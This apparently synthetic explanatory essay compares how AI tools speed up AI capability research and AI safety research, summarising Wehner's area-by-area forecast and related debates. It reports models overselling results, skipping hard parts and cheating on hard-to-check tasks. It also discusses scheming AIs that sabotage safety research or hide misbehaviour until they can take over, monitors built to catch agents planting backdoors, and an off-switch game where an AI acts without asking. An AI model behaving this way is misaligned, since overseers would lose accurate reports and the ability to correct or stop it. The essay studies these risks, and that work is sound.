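# How AI-driven productivity gains in engineering affect the relative pace of AI safety and capability work

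## What is being compared, and why the order of progress matters

Engineers at artificial intelligence (AI) companies now hand much of their programming to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code with little step-by-step direction. Researchers at these companies use the same systems to plan experiments and analyse the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) reported that AI already generated half of the new code at Google, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

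Some people use AI tools to make AI systems more powerful. Others use them to ensure that the systems do what people want, or to keep attackers out. If AI speeds up the first kind of work much more than the others, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone knows how to control them. It is hard to say whether it does. Chan and colleagues list this as an open question, noting that there is little data on whether productivity has risen equally in safety teams and other teams. The evidence is mostly indirect, and comes from trials on coding tasks, surveys of staff and economic models of research.

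### The kinds of work

*Capability work* is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost. For example, a capability engineer might rewrite the program that divides a training run among thousands of chips, so that fewer chips sit idle and the model costs less to train.

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A researcher might give a model a programming test that it can pass either honestly or by tampering with the grader, run the test a thousand times, and read the transcripts to see how often the model cheats and what triggers the cheating.

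*Security engineering* means finding, fixing and preventing flaws that let attackers misuse or break into software, including the AI companies' own systems. A typical task is fixing a flaw in the server that stores a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. *Safety work* covers alignment research, security engineering and testing AI systems for dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon.

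Safety and capability researchers do much the same work from hour to hour. Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development, in which they include safety and security research, into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An alignment researcher debugs code and watches for failed runs just as a capability researcher does, so a better coding agent helps both. How much it helps each depends on how much of their work consists of tasks the agent does well.

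The kinds of work also overlap in their results. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is alignment research, but it also makes a product that customers will pay more for. A system that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. The definitions above classify work by purpose because outsiders can usually learn a team's purpose from its plans and budget, while the effects of a result may take years to appear. The drawback is that hours spent on safety work are a poor measure of how much the work reduces risk.

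### Four measures of gain

People often confuse four quantities when they make claims about AI and productivity. In an example from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. If the dashboard would have taken her two days by hand and takes an hour with AI, her *speed gain* on that task is about sixteenfold.

Her *value gain* is how much more useful work she delivers, including the effect of any change in which tasks she chooses. Without AI, she might have made do with a plain chart instead of building the dashboard. In that case, the sixteenfold figure compares her hour with two days she would not have spent, and the benefit is only how much more useful the dashboard is than the chart. For this reason, METR asked about value rather than speed when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April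 2026.

Two attempts to measure speed gains from records of real work produced estimates that their analysts regard as upper bounds. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold on the tasks where they used it. The analyst believed the true productivity multiplier was substantially lower and called the figures a soft upper bound. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours' worth of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer can work more than 24 hours in a day, so AI very probably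 contributed. Epoch AI also treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently, and a longer contribution is not necessarily more valuable.

A researcher's *uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies her effective labour. An uplift of 3 is equivalent to doing every part of her job three times as fast, including the parts AI barely helps with. Suppose she spends half her week on coding, which AI makes ten times as fast, and half on reading, thinking and meetings, which AI doesn't speed up. The work that used to take her a week now takes 55% of a week, so her uplift is about 1.8.

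The last quantity is a field's *pace of progress*, or how fast its results advance. This depends on labour, on how hard the remaining problems are, and on *compute*, the computing power used to train AI models, run them and carry out experiments. If every member of a team has an uplift of 3 but their experiments still wait in the same queue for chips, the team's findings will come less than three times as fast. A tenfold speed gain on coding tasks can therefore leave the pace of progress almost unchanged, and a comparison between safety and capability work is only meaningful if it uses the same quantity for both.

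### Differential technological development

The worry about which field moves faster is older than today's AI. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the name *differential technological development* to the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it, and that with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

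The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg points out that nothing forced people to develop long sea voyages before vaccines, and suggests that the opposite order would have spared the New World massive epidemics. Today, Google and the US National Security Agency are among those racing to put quantum-resistant encryption in place before quantum computers are developed fully enough to crack nearly all the encryption now in use.

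*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's few paragraphs into guidance for research funders, regulators and companies. It distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, as carbon capture does with a fossil-fuel power plant. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. A substitute delivers the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does. Alignment research aims to produce safety technology in this sense, and much of security engineering is defensive.

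The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg, who gives more detailed conditions, expects the approach to work best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and worse with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, so it fits these conditions poorly. He still finds the case for putting alignment first very clear, because powerful AI that arrived before any method of making it safe would probably be disastrous.

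Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide funding. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which sounds defensive, would make an American nuclear first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies most worth hastening, since it could help control the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would list it now. He does not reject differential technological development, but he wants independent evaluators to check regularly whether a line of work still reduces risk. His doubt applies most to work that serves both safety and capability, such as instruction-following, and little to fixing a server vulnerability.

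In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a political version of the idea called "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. *d/acc* (2025), his follow-up, restates the aim of building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving central authorities more power. On this view, a safeguard should not depend on the right people, or the right AIs, being in charge.

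Buterin takes one criticism from AI safety researchers especially seriously. They say people could build all the defences he wants if very capable AI were half a century away, but it may be only three years until AI matches humans in general and another three until superintelligence. On that schedule, speeding up the good technologies is not enough, and someone must also slow the bad ones. In response, he supports legal liability for harm done with AI. If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would favour a standing ability to cut available global compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. The dispute is about whether there is enough time, because a protective technology that is gaining on a dangerous one is of no use if it is still behind when the danger arrives.

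### How two faster fields can change places

Suppose that a dangerous capability is 10 years of work away at the present pace and the safeguard against it is 8 years away, so the safeguard would arrive two years earlier. AI tools then give capability researchers an uplift of 4 and safety researchers an uplift of 2. Assume for simplicity that each field's pace rises by its full uplift. The capability now takes 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 years and the safeguard takes 8 ÷ 2 = 4 years. Although safety researchers work twice as fast as before, the world is exposed to the dangerous capability for a year and a half before the safeguard is ready.

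| Case | Capability arrives after | Safeguard arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 10 years | 8 years | Safeguard leads by 2 years |
| Uplift of 4 for capability, 2 for safety | 2.5 years | 4 years | Capability leads by 1.5 years |
| Uplift of 4 for both | 2.5 years | 2 years | Safeguard leads by 6 months |

Which arrives first depends on the ratio of the uplifts and on the head start. Here the safeguard stays ahead only if the capability uplift is less than 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times the safety uplift, so if the capability uplift is 4, the safety uplift must be more than 3.2. If the safeguard had been only 4 years away at the outset, a safety uplift of 2, half the capability uplift, would have been enough for it to arrive first, after 2 years. Safety work done before the tools improve therefore has value apart from any uplift, because it increases the head start.

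Unequal gains can also help safety. Chan and colleagues imagine a case where research on AI forecasting, which could predict how and when attackers might strike, is easier to automate than research on AI's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Automated research would then strengthen the world's defences at every level of danger.

Equal gains in both fields can still leave a period of danger without protection, although Bostrom called developments that help offence and defence equally "neutral from a security perspective". In the last row of the table, an uplift of 4 in both fields keeps the safeguard ahead of the danger but cuts its lead from two years to six months. Suppose that once the safeguard exists, companies need a year to install it and regulators need the same year to require it. Without AI tools, protection is in place after 9 years, a year before the danger.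 With the uplift, it is in place after 3 years, six months after the danger arrives, because installation and rule-making still take a year.

Chan and colleagues make the general version of this argument. It already takes years to understand a new technology and work out a response, and this may not speed up when research does. Workers could lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, and officials in a hurry could pass restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. Chan and colleagues also think rapid progress might push governments into reforms they would otherwise put off, and better forecasting tools might help institutions adapt. Faster research would also bring the benefits of AI sooner, which have to be weighed against the risk.

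There are three main views on how AI assistance is shifting the balance between safety and capability work. The first is that capability research gains first, mainly because its success is easier to measure. The second is that safety research can keep pace or even gain more. The third is that the tools matter less than how companies divide their staff, compute and money. The disagreement is largely over factual questions: which tasks and workers gain most from AI, how much faster coding speeds up research, how far AI can do alignment research itself, and whether it helps people who secure software more than those who attack it.

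## The view that capability research gains first

The case for this view starts with the claim that success is easier to check in capability work than in safety work. An engineer who rewrites a training program to waste less chip time can measure the saving the same day. An alignment researcher who retrains a model to stop it tampering with its tests may see the tampering fall to zero and still not know whether the model has become honest or has learned to recognise when it is being tested. Unlike the alignment researcher's work, the engineer's has high *checkability*, meaning that one can easily and reliably tell whether it succeeded.

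AI can help more with work whose results are easy to check. Developers improve a coding agent by rewarding it when it succeeds, so they need a reliable way to recognise success. An engineer using the agent can let it make fifty attempts and keep one that passes an automatic test, but without such a test someone has to read all fifty.

Today's agents fit this pattern fairly well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do significantly worse on challenges that require strategic judgement or predicting what an adversary will do. METR's examples of easily verified work include finding software vulnerabilities, so by the argument from checkability, part of security engineering should also see the faster gains.

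*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's transcripts for what makes agents much stronger on some tasks than on others, and found little or no support for any of its hypotheses. The author attributes this mostly to the dataset and the method, but became more doubtful that simple, measurable properties of tasks can describe the pattern.

### Three grades of feedback

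The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research into three grades according to how people evaluate it.

In "number go up" research, evaluators ask whether a precise measure improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These questions leave more room for judgement, but new experiments and mathematical checks can settle many of them. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, no experiment or proof is available when people need the answer, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith thinks humans have a strong record of evaluating work in normal science and a weak one in conceptual research.

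Capability research includes a lot of work of the first grade and some of the second. Alignment research includes some of the first, because researchers can count how often a model cheats or flatters its user, and a lot of the second. It also includes conceptual work, such as identifying how an AI system might come to deceive its developers, or judging whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe.

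On this account the lag is mostly in conceptual work. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment experiments, which he thinks are about as hard to evaluate as experiments in other sciences. The lag therefore matters more if more conceptual work is necessary. He assumes that making superintelligence safe will take a lot of conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that people can, without major conceptual advances, build an AI that does expert-level alignment research.

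In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less reassured by experiments. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful AI would cause harm once deployed, but nobody can safely deploy it to find out. They instead measure stand-ins, such as its answers on honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models. There are no clear criteria for deciding what a stand-in reveals about the real system, and human judgement is systematically wrong on some tasks of this sort. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such tasks are more common in alignment research than in capability research, where developers can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.

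Safety researchers already have many metrics. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences as part of a critique of the field's neglect of racial harm. Of the 2,182 papers classed as safety research, 94% relied on automated metrics. But a safety metric can improve while the danger stays the same. This also limits what early successes at automation can show, because the results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cover only alignment tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure.

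Chan and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour.

Errors are also harder to recover from in safety work. Carlsmith points out that if an AI's mistake ruins a training run, the company can try again, but if mistaken evidence leads it to treat a dangerous system as safe, it may not get a second chance. In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter argued that developers can ultimately judge capability by revenue but have only fallible human judgement to assess alignment. The commenter concluded that capability research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

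Another commenter in that discussion questioned whether even normal science is so easy to check. A researcher can usually confirm that an idea is missing from a paper once an AI reviewer points it out, but has no way to confirm a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that capability researchers face the same problem when they ask an AI for a better model design, because they can test the designs it suggests but not the ones it misses. A weakness of AI tools therefore supports the view that capability gains first only if it hurts alignment research more than capability research.

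### Engineering, data and money

Language models are better at engineering and routine tasks than at finding new ideas. Improving the software around an agent is mostly engineering, while alignment theory involves very little, so a coding agent may speed up the first kind of work much more than the second.

AI systems also have less safety research than capability research to learn from. By Silva's count, safety papers made up 0.5% of accepted conference papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026), which uses a broader definition and a different set of conferences, puts the share at about 9% in 2022 and 12% in 2025. In both counts the share is small but growing, so this disadvantage should shrink.

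The argument from money is that companies have most reason to pay for making AI good at work that improves their products. An agent rarely becomes reliable at a job unless someone collects examples, builds practice tasks and fixes the tools for that particular job. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that AIs are especially good at AI research and development because companies are trying hard to make them so, and because the work is fairly easy to verify.

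Companies' wider spending suggests the same priorities. Olson (2026), in the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. None of this directly measures how much companies spend on adapting AI tools to safety research, which the argument depends on.

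Commercial pressure can also help alignment researchers. Customers want AI that can design products, plan business strategy and search for cancer treatments, all of which are hard to score. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to work hard at getting good results from AI on tasks that are difficult to check, and their methods would plausibly carry over to alignment. But he worries that a company might automate capability research first, because its benefits come soonest, and reach the harder sciences only when its systems are already dangerous.

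Whether the methods carry over depends on which methods they are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models from before the spring of 2026. The models oversold their results, skipped the tricky parts of a task and sometimes cheated, mostly on large tasks that were hard to check. The researcher thought this probably hurt safety work only modestly more than capability work at the time, but expected the difference to grow as companies fixed the problems that hurt them most.

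If companies fix these faults by gathering better training data on capability tasks, safety researchers may gain little. If companies instead find general ways to make good conduct on easy tasks carry over to hard ones, safety researchers gain too, unless the AIs are secretly working against them. The researcher gave a 70% chance that these exact faults would be much reduced within a year, but thought similar ones were very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

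### Wehner's forecast for ten research areas

Jan Wehner combined these considerations in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, where "takeoff" means very rapid progress driven by AI that does AI research. He begins with two imagined futures. In the first, AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030, and a single year brings advances like those of 2015 to 2025. Alignment research speeds up only in 2032 because it needs new ideas and lacks clear feedback. In the second, AI helps safety researchers solve key problems in 2030, while capability research does not speed up until 2032 because it depends on ever larger amounts of compute.

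To judge which future is more likely, Wehner forecast the order in which areas of research would reach a tenfold speedup, making in one year the progress that would take ten with current tools. He did not forecast dates, and he thought his conclusions would be about the same for any speedup between twofold and thirtyfold. He chose five areas of safety research and five of capability research and scored each on how readily AI could speed it up.

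| Area | What researchers in it do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | **5.21 (average)** |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with, say, making weapons | 5.93 |
| AI control | Prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 5.53 |
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise AI on work they cannot easily judge | 4.76 |
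| Alignment theory | Study in the abstract how AI goals arise and go wrong | 4.04 |
| **Capability** | | **6.45 (average)** |
| Agent scaffolding | Build the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Cut the compute needed to train and run models | 7.09 |
| Data generation and curation | Produce and select training material | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Refine a model after its first, general training | 6.21 |
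| Pre-training algorithms | Improve the first, general training | 5.37 |

Four of the five capability areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is pre-training, which scores below three of the safety areas because its experiments need so much compute.

Each score combines ratings from 1 to 10 on seven factors, which Wehner weighted by importance. A higher rating means AI can speed up the area more easily. The two right-hand columns average his ratings over the five areas in each group.

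| Factor | Weight | An area rates high if... | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | success is easy to verify | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Compute or labour | 2.5 | progress waits for labour rather than chips | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Insight or engineering | 1.5 | the work is mostly engineering | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Task length | 1.0 | its tasks are short | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | AI companies want to automate it | 3.95 | 9.13 |
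| Scheming risk | 0.4 | a hostile AI would have little reason to sabotage it | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Data availability | 0.2 | AI has many papers and programs to learn from | 3.25 | 6.80 |

A *scheming* AI secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. It would have much more reason to sabotage research that might expose it than research that makes AI more powerful. Wehner halved the weight on this factor because he was unsure whether scheming would be a problem.

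Safety research has a large advantage only on compute. AI tools add labour, which helps most where labour is the *bottleneck*, the input that limits progress. Alignment theory needs almost no chips, so it gets the full 10 on this factor, while pre-training gets 2.12.

To compute a score, one multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights, which is 8.6. For alignment theory, taking the factors in the order of the table:

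(1.38 × 2.5) + (10.00 × 2.5) + (1.50 × 1.5) + (2.12 × 1.0) + (1.88 × 0.5) + (1.00 × 0.4) + (3.00 × 0.2) = 34.76

34.76 ÷ 8.6 = 4.04

The compute factor accounts for 25 of the 34.76 points. Alignment theory comes last despite having the highest possible rating on one of the two most heavily weighted factors, because its other ratings are so low. The same calculation reproduces all ten of Wehner's published scores.

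The decimals make the scores look more exact than they are. Wehner based his own ratings on a skim of papers and AI-written reports about the daily work in each area. For data availability he also considered the number of papers on Google Scholar, and for insight he had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area. He then combined his ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which rated every area on every factor, weighting his own five to three. The models have probably learned from much of the same writing as he did. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asked readers to take its conclusions lightly.

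The scores also do not measure how much more, or how many years sooner, AI will speed up one area than another. Agent scaffolding scored 7.35 and alignment theory 4.04, but this does not mean that AI will speed up scaffolding 1.8 times as much. The order would matter much less if a single advance in AI sped up every area at nearly the same time, which Wehner thinks is possible.

### What happens when the weights change

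Wehner is as unsure of his weights as of his ratings, but anyone can change the weights and see what happens to the result.

| Weights | Safety | Capability | Capability's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Wehner set them | 5.21 | 6.45 | 1.24 |
| All seven equal | 4.34 | 7.02 | 2.68 |
| Scheming at 0 | 5.40 | 6.34 | 0.94 |
| Scheming and economic incentive at 0 | 5.50 | 6.16 | 0.66 |
| Feedback quality at 0 | 5.94 | 6.02 | 0.08 |
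| Compute or labour at 5.44 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 0 |

Capability research still leads by 0.94 without the fear of scheming AI, so the forecast does not rest mostly on that factor, contrary to one reader's suggestion. Dangerous capability evaluations do then move slightly ahead of data generation in the ranking of individual areas. If companies also had no financial reason to prefer one kind of research, capability would keep about half its lead. Giving every factor equal weight more than doubles the lead, so Wehner did not get his result by putting most weight on the factors where capability research is furthest ahead.

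Feedback quality matters far more. The two groups almost tie if its weight is set to zero. They also almost tie if Wehner's weights stay the same but safety research's average feedback rating rises from 3.43 to 7.50, matching capability research. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the qualitative claim by Carlsmith, Bowkis and Chan that people can check capability work much more easily than safety work. Some of Wehner's readers thought he had misjudged other factors, such as task length and the value of large quantities of mediocre work.

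Another reader objected that all of Wehner's capability areas belong to the current way of building language models. The transformer, the design behind those models, came from a new idea rather than steady engineering, and the next large advance might too. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant in that case, since capability research would need the kind of insight he rates as hard to automate.

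Raising the weight on compute could also overturn the result. Safety research would draw level if that weight rose from 2.5 to about 5.4, more than twice the weight on feedback. This is a large change, but someone who believes that capability researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on could reasonably make it. On that view, extra labour from AI would do little for capability research, however easy its results are to check.

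## The view that safety research can keep pace or gain more

Safety research may keep pace with capability research, or gain more from AI, because it depends less on chips. Three other arguments for this view concern the time needed to test a very capable model, the usefulness of mediocre work in large quantities, and AI's recent success in mathematics.

### Labour where chips are not the limit

To find out whether a new design makes large models more capable, a company may have to train a large model, and hiring more researchers does not make the training run finish sooner. A safety researcher can check whether an existing model tampers with its tests just by running it, which takes far less compute.

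Safety researchers can also choose cheap experiments over expensive ones. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Africa, 2026) reports enthusiasm at Anthropic for running ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a big model. Coding agents can set up and analyse all ten, so researchers' time is less of a limit than it was.

But extra labour helps only if it is the kind that is scarce. Africa divides alignment research into four kinds of work and, in forecasts from March 2026, expects AI to help much more with some than with others.

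| Kind of work | Example | What Africa expected of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Run a standard set of tests on a new model | Near-full automation of most tasks within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for flattery | Agents do much of the experimental work by mid-2027, if recent trends hold |
| Formalisation | Define deception precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain, with no leap within 18 months |
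| Strategic judgement | Decide which dangers deserve most attention | Help at the margins; probably the last to be automated |

Africa thinks that most of his team's research agendas are stuck at formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. In three of the five agendas, the researchers say they have not yet found the right questions. If this is typical, alignment research is short of a kind of labour that AI does not supply in bulk. Africa admits that the evidence for his forecast about formalisation is thin, and he knew of no good benchmark for it.

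The advantage on compute may also be smaller than it looks. A safety team that runs hundreds of agents needs a lot of compute for the agents themselves, even if its experiments use little. Wehner also noted that extra labour could help capability researchers get more out of the chips they have by designing better experiments or making training more efficient.

### Capability tests that take a week

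Wehner rated safety and capability research almost equal on the length of their tasks. Rohin Shah, who works on Google DeepMind's technical safety team, disagreed in the comments. He thought the ratings might suit today's AI but not the much more advanced systems that would automate research.

To tell whether they have made progress, capability researchers usually have to measure a model's ability. The obvious way is to give the model difficult tasks and see how well it does, but this becomes very slow once the model does well at most tasks that take a week. If a researcher needs twenty rounds of testing and adjustment, each building on the last, the testing takes less than a day with hour-long tests but almost five months with week-long ones. According to Shah, capability researchers could either work hard to make the tests faster or find a quicker substitute measure. Meanwhile, many alignment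 researchers could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours.

Wehner replied that he was happy to defer to Shah, who had a closer view of this work. He asked why capability tasks would be longer, and whether this applied to every area of capability research. Shah made two exceptions. Researchers who make training or inference more efficient hold the model's ability constant, so they only need to measure the cost. Researchers who work on pre-training already have a good measure that is easy to compute, perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Shah also decided that his point was about feedback quality, not task length.

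This change matters because feedback quality has two and a half times the weight of task length in Wehner's forecast. Shah's argument covers three of the five capability areas: post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding. Even if the feedback rating of all three fell to 1, the lowest possible, capability research would still have the higher average, but its lead would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.20. Three safety areas (dangerous capability evaluations, AI control and interpretability) would then outrank every capability area except efficiency, whereas capability areas now hold nearly all the top places.

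A third participant asked whether Shah only meant that safety researchers had more easy discoveries left to make. Shah said he meant something stronger. A core question in safety is whether a model behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it has enough power to take over. Researchers cannot test this by giving the model that power, so they use substitute tests, many of which are quick.

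Shah's answer also exposes a weakness in his argument. Safety tests are short largely because researchers have given up on the test that would settle the question. Capability researchers can use imperfect substitutes too, and can check them more easily because they can occasionally run the week-long test and compare the results, while nobody can stage a real takeover to check a safety test.

Task length is also usually measured by the time a human would need. An agent may finish a week's worth of human work in hours, and a company can run many such tests at once, so the delay might be much shorter than a week. And some safety researchers will face the same delay as capability researchers. For example, they have to measure ability on long tasks to learn whether a model could carry out a month-long cyberattack.

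### The use of mediocre work

Ben West, another commenter on the forecast, suggested that Wehner had left out how much an area gains from quantity as opposed to quality. Having many mediocre ideas for improving pre-training is probably not very useful, but researchers in AI control could use a large number of attacks even if they were mediocre.

Suppose safety researchers are building a monitor to catch an AI agent that plants a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets an intruder in later. To train and test the monitor, they need many records of agents slipping in a backdoor while doing programming work. West thought such records would be useful even if the attacks would fool only amateurs. A model too weak to have a good research idea can still write thousands of such records.

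Testing a monitor on more attacks measures its miss rate more precisely. If a monitor misses 1% of attacks, a test with 100 attacks estimates that rate with a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the rate. With 10,000 attacks, the standard error is about a tenth of a point, which is small enough for researchers to tell whether a change to the monitor has reduced its misses from 1% to 0.5%.

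Wehner liked the suggestion and added it to his post as a possible additional factor. He agreed that it would favour AI control and thought that dangerous capability evaluations would also benefit a lot. But he did not include it in his calculation and wrote that it did not affect his conclusions. He also pointed out that it overlaps with checkability, because producing many bad attempts does no harm if one can easily tell good work from bad.

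However, this argument favours only some areas of safety research. Data generation, which Wehner counts as capability research, is one of the clearest beneficiaries. West himself observed that training methods that need many examples could use huge amounts of mediocre data. Alignment theory also wouldn't gain much from a thousand weak ideas if experts had to read them all.

There is also a limit to what researchers can learn from crude attacks. Testing a monitor on ten thousand of them gives a precise estimate of how often it misses crude attacks, but little information about how it would do against a model that hides backdoors better than any human. The extra data is most useful for safeguards against weak or careless models, and for finding faults in a monitor before experts spend time on subtler attacks.

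### The proofs of autumn 2026

Yudhister Kumar argued in May 2026 that AI might help safety most in alignment theory. AI would seem to have least to offer there, since Wehner rated alignment theory only 1.50 out of 10 for how much of it is engineering rather than new insight. But Kumar expected that by early 2027 AI would find proofs for almost any well-specified problem more efficiently than practically any human expert. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a median forecast of December 2028 for an AI researcher better than any human. Between those dates, people could use AI to prove things about how models behave before AI transformed capability research.

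The first part of this forecast has held up well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called that day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. The best-known computer science result among them is a proof of the unique games conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

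The conjecture concerns networks of points, each of which needs one of many colours. Each link has a rule under which the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if two rules clash. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a network where some colouring obeys, say, 99% of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Many results about the limits of approximation follow from the conjecture.

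OpenAI also released a proof that L = BPL, which means that a computer with very little memory gains no essential power from flipping coins. Experts had little doubt that this was true, but a community of researchers had been trying to prove it.

These proofs are good evidence that AI can do work that depends on insight. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the unique games conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the proof used a completely new and bizarre construction. Another result answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007, which was whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it could consult the right classical source of answers. Most researchers expected the answer to be no, but the AI proved that it is yes. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

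All of this happened in a field where results can be checked very reliably. The proofs of the unique games conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that apparently almost none of the 372 proofs had been understood by a human yet. Moshkovitz found the unique games paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. A developer can still automatically discard a wrong proof, however strange the idea behind it, and keep a correct one even if no expert can follow it.

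### Insight and checkability in Wehner's forecast

Even if the autumn proofs show that AI is no longer worse at new ideas than at engineering, and Wehner's insight factor should therefore have no weight, alignment theory would still come last.

| Change to Wehner's forecast | Score of alignment theory | Rank among the ten areas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 10th |
| Insight has no weight | 4.58 | 10th |
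| Feedback rating rises from 1.38 to 7.50 | 5.82 | 6th |
| Both | 6.73 | 3rd |

The 7.50 is the average feedback rating of the capability areas. With feedback that good and no penalty for insight, alignment theory would overtake every area except agent scaffolding and efficiency, and its lead on compute would then matter a great deal. But with poor feedback, it would stay at the bottom of the list even if an AI had brilliant ideas. The implications of AI mathematics for alignment therefore depend mainly on how much of alignment theory people can turn into statements that a computer can check.

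### Choosing what to prove

Some safety research is already in mathematical form. Aaron Roth's syllabus for *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* includes theorems about combining many people's preferences and about debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. Aaronson's lecture abstract, *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, lists other problems to which theorists might contribute, such as marking AI-written text so that people can detect it and guaranteeing that a model will behave well in situations unlike its training.

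Another topic in Roth's course, the off-switch game, illustrates how much a proof can settle. In this game an AI decides whether to let a person switch it off. Suppose the AI wants what is good for the person and is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of costing her 10. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or let her decide. If she always decides correctly, the expected values are:

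Act at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2

Let her decide: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

So the AI does best by leaving the decision to her. Now suppose she decides correctly only with probability *q*. Letting her decide is then worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4. If *q* is below 0.6, this is less than 2, and the AI does better by acting without asking.

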